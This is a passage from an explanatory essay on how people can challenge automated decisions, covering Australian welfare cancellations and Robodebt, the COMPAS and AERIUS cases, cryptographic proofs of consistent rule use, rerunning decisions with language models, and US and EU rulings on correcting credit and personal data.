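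By the time the department paused these cancellations in July 2024, there had been 985, affecting 964 people. According to the ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of those people were First Nations Australians, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service. The department had received draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the ombudsman's view that the department had passed the risk on to job seekers by waiting.

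Even if every fact in these files had been right and the official's view of the excuse had been reasonable, a person who knew how the software worked would have had a complete legal answer to the cancellation. It is less clear what they would have won. When nobody has exercised a discretion, the usual remedy is for an official to exercise it, and an official who properly considered the case might have cancelled the payment anyway.

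By then it was too late for a new decision to help people pay for food or rent, so the department offered compensation. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payments to 651 of the 964, and 604 had received an average of about A$1,445. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove how the government's mistake had affected them.

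The discretionary cancellations are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), who heads the department, expected them to resume in early 2027, with human involvement wherever the law requires it. Duggan allowed two other powers to return on 26 October 2026. One lets the department cancel payments to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a notice. The old system wrongly counted the four weeks from the missed appointment instead of the notice, which Carney says put about 310,000 people at risk of losing payments too early.

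*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in the year before the pause. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the problems. The department says it has changed the software and trained its staff. But the 2022 act also ordered it to adopt protections for people who use its digital services, and these were still a draft in late October, according to *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations). The act set no deadline, which makes the duty hard for an individual to enforce.

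### Rules about when a machine may decide

None of the 964 could have argued that the law barred computers from the process. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. This power is not limited to simple cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not settled whether a human must personally exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

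Germany has a stricter general rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a public authority to fully automate an administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or margin of judgment. Under such a rule, changing "must" to "may" would have ended full automation at once. The act also requires authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts a person raises that the automated process would miss. This lets people introduce overruling evidence, which the proposal would exclude.

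The German approach also makes a narrow review easier to accept. If machines decide only cases in which the law dictates a single answer, a review that ignores judgment misses very little. However, tax and social benefits have separate, looser rules. A German benefits office can generally automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case individually. All of these rules cover only *fully* automated decisions. In Australia an official had considered each person's excuse before the software cancelled the payment, so an agency could argue that a human was involved, much as the British tax authority did over Child Benefit.

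Another difficulty is that a court may not regard a machine's output as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template, which generated a letter to a man who owed tax and interest. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

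The Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority thought that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that the official had not done so here. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the law had to keep up with the way governments now work, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

In *Pintarich*, insisting on a human mind protected the agency, although it might sound like a protection against automation. It could do so again where a right of appeal applies only to "decisions", because a computer's output might not count as one. A clause that treats the output as the department head's own decision solves this problem by giving people something to appeal against, but it also supplies the legal authority they might otherwise have argued was missing.

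### What a legislature can authorise

An authority defect lasts only until the law changes. Australia's benefits agency made another mistake, which Carney describes as unintentional and lasting from 2004 to 2020. People's pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights, and the agency had to work out how much income belonged in each. If someone earned A$1,400 in a two-week pay period that overlapped a benefit fortnight by one week, the agency would count A$100 for each day and put A$700 in that fortnight, even if the person had worked all their shifts in the other week. This practice, known as income apportionment, was a small-scale version of averaging, and the law did not allow it either.

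In late 2025 Parliament passed the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act, which retrospectively validated the old calculations. Debts that had been unlawful were now treated as lawful from the start, although none of the figures had changed. The government offered people with affected debts payments of up to A$600. There were practical reasons for validating the calculations, since the records were old, the errors were often small and went in both directions, and recalculating millions of debts would have taken years.

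Parliament could have done the same for Robodebt, or authorised averaging in advance. The student in the example would then have had a lawful debt of A$3,900, but the amount would still have been false. Similarly, the Arkansas agency in *Ledgerwood* lost because of how it had adopted its algorithm. A properly adopted algorithm could have given Tammy Dobbs the same 32 hours.

No such argument is available when the grant of power is broad enough. If a statute lets an agency estimate income "by any method the Secretary considers appropriate", a challenger would have to show that the method was irrational, which is much harder than showing that it was inaccurate. Private companies often have similarly broad power from the start. If the terms of Marta's lender let the system decide loans of any size, she has to find a law that the lender has broken.

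Where authority is limited, though, a challenge to it can achieve things that the other grounds cannot. Nobody has to follow the system's reasoning, so the challenge works equally well against a formula and a neural network. The challenger doesn't need payslips either, and a win can protect people who never complained. But someone has to pay for the case. *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (Keller, 2022) argues that few people outside professional campaign groups have the money and expertise to attack the rules behind automated decisions. Amato had a publicly funded legal service, and the commercial funder that backed the Robodebt appeal will receive A$35 million from the settlement.

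Requiring legal authority also forces a government to ask for it in public. In early 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later stated that it would not. According to the Royal Commission, whose findings Beach quotes, the proposal avoided the question by not mentioning averaging, and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

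## Can anyone verify that the right rule was applied, and rerun the decision?

Deanna Amato's lawyers could challenge income averaging because they knew that Centrelink was using it. They needed little more than that knowledge and the statute to show an authority defect. Someone who suspects an input error or a rule error needs records from inside the system, and the system's owner may have good reasons not to release them.

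### What a challenger needs to see

Marta needs to see the recorded data, which show two car loans at €600 a month each. She also needs to know where the data came from, because the lender can delete its own copy of the duplicate loan, but only the credit bureau and the company that reported it can stop it from coming back. Anyone checking the calculation has to know which model version and threshold the lender used that day. Marta also needs a way to find out which items affected the estimate. If her file also contains an old address and a misspelt employer, she could spend weeks correcting those and still get an estimate of 0.76.

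*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that US government agencies give notices detailed enough for people to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they would have to present to contest it. In some cases, experts working for the challenger may also need to examine the code and the data used to build the system. Courts have disagreed about how much of this the law already guarantees.

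### Loomis and the 21 answers

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with other offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, among other things, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

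In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed because he could verify the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

The court ruled that a COMPAS score could not be the determining factor in whether to keep someone in the community. It also required future reports to warn judges that the weights were secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. But it gave Loomis no right to see the weights or to find out in any other way which of the 21 answers mattered. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

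A New York prisoner's case shows how little the answers help without the weights. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. He saw that his evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, which asked whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. He had caught the kind of mistake that the Wisconsin court expected people to catch, but the weights were secret in New York too, so he could not tell whether the answer had affected his score.

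Rodríguez found out by asking other prisoners for their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man got a new assessment in which only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. This was strong evidence, though not proof, because the effect of one answer can depend on the others. Rerunning Rodríguez's own assessment with that answer changed would have provided the proof. In September the official responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment.

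Few people facing a secret score live with dozens of others who have been through the same system and are willing to compare results. The secrecy may not be necessary. Washington Monthly also describes STRmix, a DNA analysis program whose makers let defendants see its source code under a protective court order. Its developer said the business depended more on training and support than on secret code. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of the recommendations by Landau and colleagues, says government contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

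### AERIUS and the duty to publish assumptions

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, asked for much more in 2017. Farms, roads and factories release nitrogen, which damages protected heaths and bogs. Under a national programme, officials used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each site and whether there was still room for it. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms, but found it hard to dispute the results of software whose workings they could not see.

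The court held that people challenging partly automated decisions could be at an unfair disadvantage because they could not check what a decision was based on. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme and the software fully, in good time and without being asked. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, a Dutch legal commentary, complained that law journals had published plenty about the nitrogen rulings but overlooked this part.

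Robodebt shows why assumptions belong on the list. If Centrelink had given the student in the earlier example only the facts it put into its calculation, she would have seen an annual income of A$26,000 and a job lasting 26 fortnights, both correct. The mistake was assuming that she had earned the same amount each fortnight. Centrelink would have had to disclose that assumption under the Dutch model, whereas disclosure on the Wisconsin model would have left it out.

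The Dutch court's case was in some ways easier than one involving a machine-learning model. The government controlled AERIUS, had no commercial interest to protect, and could state its assumptions about emissions in ordinary language. A machine-learning model may have millions of learned weights that do not correspond to any assumption a person made. Its owner could still publish the choices people did make, such as what the model predicts, which past cases it learned from and where the threshold lies.

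Once assumptions are disclosed in this way, people will also argue that some of them are wrong, a challenge the proposal would not allow. In 2019 the Council of State ruled that the nitrogen programme could not justify permits, because it relied on future improvements to nature that were not certain enough. A reviewer limited to checkable grounds could have asked whether AERIUS followed the programme, but would have needed a legal rule to question the programme itself, in this case European conservation law.

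### A phone contract in Vienna

The European Union's top court, the Court of Justice, took a position between the two in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A woman known as CK was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the company said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

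A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. To let her verify this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the stated formula produced the company's scores.

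The EU court did not go that far. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the alleged secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see. Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets first.

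This gives CK a way to learn which facts mattered, which Loomis did not get. But the Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation, and with good reason, since the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK contradicted the company's own assessment of her. CK noticed because the contradiction was obvious, but if the account had been false and plausible, she would have needed an authority with the time and skill to compare it with the real model.

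### Sealing the rule in advance

Cryptography offers a way to check a secret rule without trusting its owner or handing it to an official. Joshua Kroll and six colleagues described it in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Their aim was procedural regularity, which means that the decision maker fixed a rule beforehand and applied the same rule to everyone. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary for this nor enough, because readers cannot tell whether the published code is the code that ran. Marta's lender could use their method as follows:

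1. *Commit to the rule.* Before taking applications, the lender puts its model and threshold in a file, adds a long random number and runs the file through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and the lender publishes the string. If it later changes the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81, the string will no longer match. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, and the random number stops people from guessing likely formulas and testing them.
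2. *Apply it.* When Marta applies, the lender makes a similar commitment to her data, gives her a copy of the data and the random number, and runs the model.
3. *Prove it.* The lender sends her the decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to the committed data, produces this result. Software on her phone can check the proof without seeing the model.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers,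 your friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

Proofs about software work on the same principle. The lender translates each step of the calculation into an equation, then passes random checks that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. The checks reveal nothing about the weights.

This would catch a lender that secretly used a stricter threshold for some applicants, or that changed its rule after a complaint and pretended it had always used the new one. If the committed file sets the threshold at 0.80 but the live system uses 0.90, the lender cannot produce a valid proof for refusing someone with an estimate of 0.85.

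But the proof starts from whatever the lender put in the files. Marta's second car loan would be in the committed data, so she would receive a valid proof that 0.76 was the right estimate for someone with two car loans. Rodríguez would have received a valid proof for a score based on the wrong answer to question 19. If a programmer used take-home pay by mistake and the lender committed to that code, the proof would confirm that the lender had run that code. Someone would still have to compare the code with the written policy. The proof also wouldn't show that the law allowed the decision, or that the model was any good at predicting who repays.

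The other limitation is the time needed to generate a proof. Most credit-scoring models are small, so proofs about them are practical. Large language models perform billions of calculations to produce each word. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang generated a proof for a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters, or learned weights, in under 15 minutes. Running such a model normally takes seconds at most. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues did the same for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger than the one in *zkLLM* would need about a day for each decision. The methods are improving, so this estimate is probably too high by now, and a lender could generate proofs only for decisions that people contest.

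Methods that need less computation give up some of the secrecy. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes storing a fingerprint of a language model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments) the model writes. Anyone with a copy of the model can use the fingerprint to check whether that model plausibly produced the text.

Often the simplest solution would be to combine a commitment with the EU court's approach to trade secrets. The lender publishes the string in advance and shows the file to a regulator only if there is a dispute. The regulator checks that the file's hash matches the published string, then runs the model on Marta's data. A commitment takes a fraction of a second to make, and it addresses the main weakness of inspection, that the company might show the inspector a different model.

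### How to rerun a decision

Confirming that 0.76 was the right answer for the recorded data does not help Marta much if the data are wrong. For that she needs a rerun, which is a simple experiment:

1. Recover the data, the model version and the threshold from the original decision.
2. Run the system on the uncorrected data. It should return 0.76 again. If it doesn't, the lender has not recovered the system that refused her.
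3. Correct the data, leaving everything else alone, and run it again.
4. Compare the results. Here the estimate rises to 0.85 and the refusal becomes an approval.

The rerun should use the same version of the model as the original decision, because lenders update their models. Suppose the lender has since switched to a stricter formula, 1 minus 0.9 times the debt-to-income ratio. With her corrected ratio of 25%, Marta would get 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.775, still below 0.80. The lender could tell her that it had fixed the record and that the duplicate had made no difference. But under the formula that applied to her, she would have been approved without the duplicate, and the new refusal is due to the new formula.

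That still leaves open which version should decide her application now. The old version is fairer to her, because she would have had the loan if the lender had kept a correct record. But a company may have retired a version because it was inaccurate or discriminatory, and it would be odd to use it again. Rerunning the old version can show whether the error harmed her, and the lender or a court can then decide whether to grant the loan, pay compensation or use the new model.

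### Why a changed result should count

The theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues about incorrect features gives the logic of a successful rerun. If the lender's model is right, and it gives different decisions for Marta's true features x and her recorded features x̃, then

d(x) = d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)

The left side is the decision she should have had, and the right side is the one she got.

The equality holds only if the model is right. Suppose it overrates people whose debts take 25% of their income, and only 78% of them repay. The rerun would still give Marta 0.85 and an approval, although her true features warrant a refusal by the lender's own standard. The theorem would not apply, but she would probably get the loan anyway, because the lender has already used the same model to lend to many people like her. A rerun therefore treats her consistently with other applicants, but correctly only to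 the extent that the model is right.

### Letting people ask "what if?"

The lender controls the rerun described above, and it may not want to look for its own mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people what-if access, so they could enter a limited set of alternative facts and see what the model returns. Marta could remove one car loan and see the estimate rise to 0.85 before spending time getting documents from the bureau. Rodríguez could have changed the answer to question 19 himself. Freiesleben and colleagues think the EU right to an explanation arguably covers this already. The ruling on CK's phone contract gives them some support, because the court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but it did not mention access to the model.

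Huang and Grote suggest a similar scheme and stress that the person affected should choose the questions. If the company chose them, it could give only answers that were true but useless, such as telling a rejected job applicant that a doctorate would have helped. They also propose providing caseworkers, because many people would not know what to ask.

The drawback is that the answers reveal the model. Marta's lender uses a formula so simple that two queries would expose it. She would learn that a ratio of 25% gives an estimate of 0.85 and a ratio of 40% gives 0.76. The estimate falls by 0.09 as the ratio rises by 0.15, so it falls by 0.09 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6 times any increase in the ratio. Extending the line back to a ratio of zero gives 1, so the formula is 1 minus 0.6 times the ratio. Realistic models take many more queries, but a competitor with unlimited access could build a good copy.

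Huang and Grote note that answering queries can also compromise privacy by revealing sensitive information, for example about people whose records the developers used to train the model. Techniques to prevent this work only if the company limits the number of queries, and each query it refuses makes it less likely that someone will find an error.

This trade-off looks manageable for input errors. Marta already suspects the second car loan, so she needs one query, and the lender could answer "approve" or "refuse" without giving the estimate. The lender could also require every query to start from her own file and change only the facts she disputes. People who have no idea what went wrong would need more queries. They might do better to go through the record with the lender first, as Huang and Grote recommend for clerical errors.

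### Models that disappear

A rerun or a what-if query needs a working copy of the system. Landau and colleagues recommend that a government system be able to reproduce any decision when someone challenges it, which means keeping old versions of the system, their parameters and thorough records. They add that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability in certain contexts, and that agencies should not use them there.

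Storing a formula is easy, and storing a machine-learning model costs little compared with building it, but many organisations rent their models. If Marta's lender sends files to an AI company's language model over the internet, the lender may never have a copy of the model, and AI companies regularly withdraw old versions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that does not mean a lender could use a retired model to settle a complaint. A lender that wants to rerun decisions later could use a model whose weights it can download and keep, or negotiate access to old versions in its contract.

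People can also complain long after the events in question. One family in the British Child Benefit scheme heard from the tax authority two years after the trip that had raised the authority's suspicions, and Amato's case concerned benefits from seven years earlier. The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which would be far too short in both cases unless another law required them to be kept longer.

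### Models that change their minds

Even a preserved model may not give the same answer twice. A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. In theory, identical files should then produce identical decisions.

Language models often give different answers when the same request is rerun. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process several people's requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and can change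 which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. The reproducible version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test on a smaller model. A company that cannot reproduce its system's answers has therefore usually chosen speed over reproducibility.

Those 80 answers were about the physicist Richard Feynman and differed mostly in wording. A change in the conclusion is more worrying. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked three leading models which side should win in 500 disputes based on real cases. Even at a temperature of zero, the most consistent model gave conflicting answers to about a tenth of the questions, and the least consistent to about half. These models date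 from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. The questions were deliberately hard, but the decisions people contest will often be close too.

Suppose Marta's lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole file and answers "approve" or "refuse". It refuses her, she reports the duplicate, and a reviewer runs each version of the file 20 times:

| File | Approve | Refuse |
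|---|---|---|
| Two car loans (uncorrected) | 6 | 14 |
| One car loan (corrected) | 15 | 5 |

The duplicate matters, since removing it raises the approval rate from 30% to 75%, a gap unlikely to arise by chance in 20 runs with it and 20 without. But a single rerun could mislead the reviewer. The model would refuse Marta again one time in four, and the error would then seem harmless. Someone with the same 30% chance but no error in their file could also ask for a rerun and be approved by luck. With three attempts, that person would have a 66% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7³).

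The reviewer should therefore settle the number of runs in advance, test both versions of the file, and go by the majority, which means Marta gets the loan. The table also shows that she had a 30% chance of approval with the wrong data and would have a 25% chance of refusal with the right data. The lender had been deciding applications like hers partly by chance, and correcting her file won't fix that. Making the calculations reproducible could fix it by giving each applicant the same answer every time, but it wouldn't make that answer a good one.

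### Who decides whether the error mattered?

If a decision can be rerun, a reviewer can find out whether an error mattered without understanding the model. This is an advantage over human decisions. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS scores. That may well be true, but nobody can check it by having the judge decide the case again without having seen the scores.

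If the lender has lost the old version, it may offer a similar assurance that the second car loan made no difference. The lender deserves less trust than the judge, because it could have kept the evidence. Asking an expert to study the file would not help much if nobody can follow the model's reasoning. The practical answer is to decide in advance who bears the risk. A law could presume that an error affected the result if it concerned a fact the system used, unless the decision maker can show otherwise by rerunning the decision. Some people would get a new decision because of trivial errors, but organisations would have a strong reason to keep their old models.

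The presumption would be most useful where a system's output is the decision. Where an official uses a score as one consideration among several, a rerun can correct the score but not how the official weighed it. Rodríguez went before the parole board again in January 2017 with the same high score, and the board released him. The score was evidently not decisive at that hearing. It may have been decisive the previous July, when the board cited it as a significant concern, but only a new hearing could have tested that, and he had to wait six months for one.

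## Where does data end and judgment begin?

A rerun can show whether an error mattered only after someone has established what the record should have said. For Marta's duplicate car loan, one letter is enough to establish that. Suppose instead that her brother took out the second loan using her identity card. The loan would be real, the paperwork would carry her name, and the only evidence that she had nothing to do with it might be her own word. To decide whether the record should list the debt as hers, a reviewer would then have to judge whether to believe her.

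American judges have had to decide which errors in a credit report are definite enough to sue over. Their rulings are the best test so far of the line between data and judgment, which the proposal depends on.

### From "factual" errors to "readily verifiable" ones

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus and the furnishers that supply their data to investigate disputed information, but it does not define accuracy. For years many courts distinguished factual disputes from legal ones. A company could be liable for ignoring evidence of a wrong balance, but not for failing to resolve a legal argument about whether the debt was valid. The distinction was hard to apply because many debt disputes involve both.

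The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, abandoned it in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations Incorporated* (2024). Tanethia Holden had agreed to buy a timeshare in Las Vegas in 120 monthly payments and stopped paying after the third. Her contract said that if she defaulted, the company would keep what she had paid and both sides would be free of their obligations. She thought this ended the deal, but the company thought she still owed the rest and reported the debt.

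The court said it was "beside the point" whether the dispute was factual or legal. It asked whether the alleged error was "objectively and readily verifiable", a phrase it took from the federal appeals court in New York. Holden lost because Florida judges had read similar contracts in opposite ways.

Some legal questions are checkable under this test. The Eleventh Circuit earlier allowed a claim over a credit report that ignored the clear effect of a bankruptcy order. If Florida's highest court ruled on the timeshare clause, Holden's complaint could become checkable too, even if her file stayed the same.

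In *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit adopted the same test. Roberts's former landlord had billed her $791.14 on top of her deposit, partly for a new stove. She said the landlord had made up the charges to punish her for asserting her rights under the lease. Each time she disputed the debt, the collection agency only asked the landlord whether it was valid.

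"Furnishers are not tribunals," the court wrote, so they don't have to assess witnesses' credibility or decide whether someone acted out of spite. But they might be able to verify that a customer has paid a debt, or that it never existed. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to sort Roberts's allegations into these two kinds. A single invoice can raise both, since a receipt could show whether the landlord bought a stove, but not whether it billed her in retaliation. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor concluded that the ruling leaves a significant "gray area".

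The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a narrower view of accuracy in *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025). Mary Reyes found more than $2,500 of charges she did not recognise on her Citibank card, which she still had. Citibank refused to cancel them because the buyer had used the card's chip, which it said nobody could duplicate. She stopped paying, Citibank reported the balance, and a lender refused her a home-improvement loan.

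The court held that Equifax's entry was accurate because the account belonged to Reyes, the charges were on it, and she had not paid them. Whether she owed the money was a matter for her and Citibank. On this view, a record can be accurate if it faithfully reports what a creditor claims. But a scoring formula counts the entry as an unpaid debt of $3,312, not as one side's claim in a dispute.

### A lease in her father's name

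The hardest of these cases is *Ward v. National Credit Systems* (2026). Robbin Ward, who lived in Colorado, was trying to refinance his mortgage when he learned that he apparently owed rent on a home in Texas. His daughter had applied for the lease in his name, using his social security number and copies of his driver's licence and social security card. She gave his real address but her own phone number, and enclosed pay slips from her job, altered to show his name. She fell behind on the rent, the landlord evicted her, and a collection agency, National Credit Systems (NCS), reported the debt as Ward's.

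Ward sent NCS an identity-theft report, a sworn statement and evidence that he lived and worked in Colorado. He said he had not authorised the application and did not know who had made it. He recognised the pay slips as his daughter's and admitted he had previously given her his licence for other purposes, but maintained that an unknown thief had stolen his details and hers. He later said he had not suspected her until he saw videos of her living in the property.

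NCS investigated the dispute for several months. It found that Ward's licence matched the one on the application and that his daughter worked for the employer named on the pay slips. It decided the debt was correct and kept reporting it.

Ward sued. In June 2024 a jury found that NCS had reported faulty information and negligently failed to investigate, and awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress. NCS asked Judge Nina Wang to overturn the verdict, but she refused in her *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2025). Whether Ward had filled out the application and whether he had let his daughter do it were "objectively verifiable facts", she wrote, and the jury had implicitly decided them.

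On 20 July 2026 the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other states, reversed the decision and ordered judgment for NCS. It adopted the "objectively and readily verifiable" test and held that Ward had failed it. To accept his account, NCS would have had to take his word that he was not involved, because he might have given his daughter permission, or found out afterwards and protected her. Even if NCS had phoned the daughter and she had confessed, it would have had to decide whether to believe her.

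Ward asked for a chance to meet the new standard in the trial court, as Public Citizen's *Tenth Circuit Finds “Objectively Verifiable” Requirement for FCRA Claims* notes. The appeals court refused because Judge Wang had already considered the standard and, in its view, applied it wrongly.

### What the test protects, and whom it leaves out

The test is reasonable because an employee of a collection agency can't put people under oath, and someone who really owes rent can also fill in an identity-theft form. If the form were always enough, genuine debts would disappear from credit reports and lenders would be misled.

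But the test protects victims least when the fraud is thorough. The Tenth Circuit contrasted Ward's case with one in Florida, where a man disputed a car loan that carried his name but the wrong address and social security number. The judge let his claim proceed because a company could check those details against its records. A thief with the real documents leaves no such mismatch. The people with access to those documents are often relatives or partners, whom victims may be reluctant to report to the police.

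Ward's lawyer, Matt Osborne, says in Denver7's *Your credit report may be harder to fix* that the test is "nowhere in the statute". The court derived it from the word "inaccurate", which it read as an objective standard. That reading is plausible, but a fact can be objective without being easy to verify. Osborne also says that companies no longer have to investigate claims they say they can't verify, which overstates the ruling. Furnishers still have to investigate disputes that a bureau forwards to them, but someone in Ward's position can't sue over a poor investigation.

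The act also requires furnishers to delete or correct information that "cannot be verified", which should have helped Ward. But the court held that this requirement did not apply, because NCS had concluded that the debt was correct. Under that reading, a furnisher must change the record if it admits it can't tell whether a debt is correct, but not if it wrongly concludes that it is.

The jury in this case did answer the question. It heard evidence for several days and believed Ward, but the appeals court set its verdict aside because a collection agency could not readily have reached the same conclusion. The court's reasoning makes some sense in a lawsuit about negligent investigation, since it would be unfair to blame NCS for missing something it had no way to find. However, it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to correct a record. A law that adopted the proposal would have to specify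 who must be able to check a fact, because a tribunal can check many things that a clerk cannot.

The Tenth Circuit suggested that Ward could have sought more evidence through the police or a regulator, or sued for a declaration that he did not owe the debt. But such a declaration does not guarantee success in a lawsuit over a credit report. Orrick's *Court finds no actionable harm in FCRA case over disputed collection tradeline* (2026) describes an Indiana woman whose credit report listed a $5,318 debt for a flat she had never occupied. She had disputed the debt four times and obtained a state court's declaration that she owed nothing. When she sued over the report, a federal judge ruled against her in March 2026 because she had not shown the kind of harm the law required.

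### Opinions as personal data in Europe

European data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide whether an official's reasoning about a person counts as that person's data. *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits. A caseworker wrote an internal memo on each application, setting out the applicant's details and statements and then analysing them under immigration law. The analysis could run to several pages and might say whether the caseworker found the applicant credible.

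The immigration service used to release these memos on request. It stopped in 2009, saying that the requests took too much work, that applicants misunderstood the analyses, and that caseworkers had become less willing to write down their views. The three applicants went to court to get their memos.

The court held that the facts in the memo, such as an applicant's name and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. According to the Asylum Law Database, the court reasoned that applicants could not check the analysis for accuracy as they could their details, so giving them access to it would not serve the purposes of data protection law. The proposal draws a very similar line. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, called the restriction wrong and contrary to the purpose of data protection.

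Three years later the court took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times and wanted to see his marked script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts.

But Nowak could not use the right of correction to improve his answers. The court said a script might be inaccurate if someone had mixed it up with another candidate's or lost some of its pages. An examiner's comments might be inaccurate if they misrecorded the examiner's evaluation. So if the examiner wrote "weak on cash flow" and meant it, the comment would be accurate even if Nowak understood cash flow well. Reyes's credit report was accurate in much the same sense, since it correctly recorded what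 Citibank believed.

### Can a score be inaccurate?

In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice said that personal data include assessments a company produces itself, such as an estimate of someone's creditworthiness. The right to correct inaccurate data therefore applies to scores in principle, but it is hard to say when a score is inaccurate.

Some cases are easy. If a lender's system calculates 0.85 and an employee types 0.58 into the file, the file is wrong. A faulty calculation can also be checked. *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that around 4 million people are due compensation for an Equifax coding error. It was enough to compare their scores with the ones the correct code would have produced, without working out how creditworthy they were.

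A score that the system calculated and recorded correctly may still be a bad prediction. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, give the example of a doctor's computer that puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The classification isn't false if the patient never develops the disease, because it only indicated a likelihood. The patient can add a statement to the record, for example with the result of a more advanced test, but this doesn't entitle the patient to have the prediction replaced. For this reason, some scholars have proposed a separate right to reasonable inferences.

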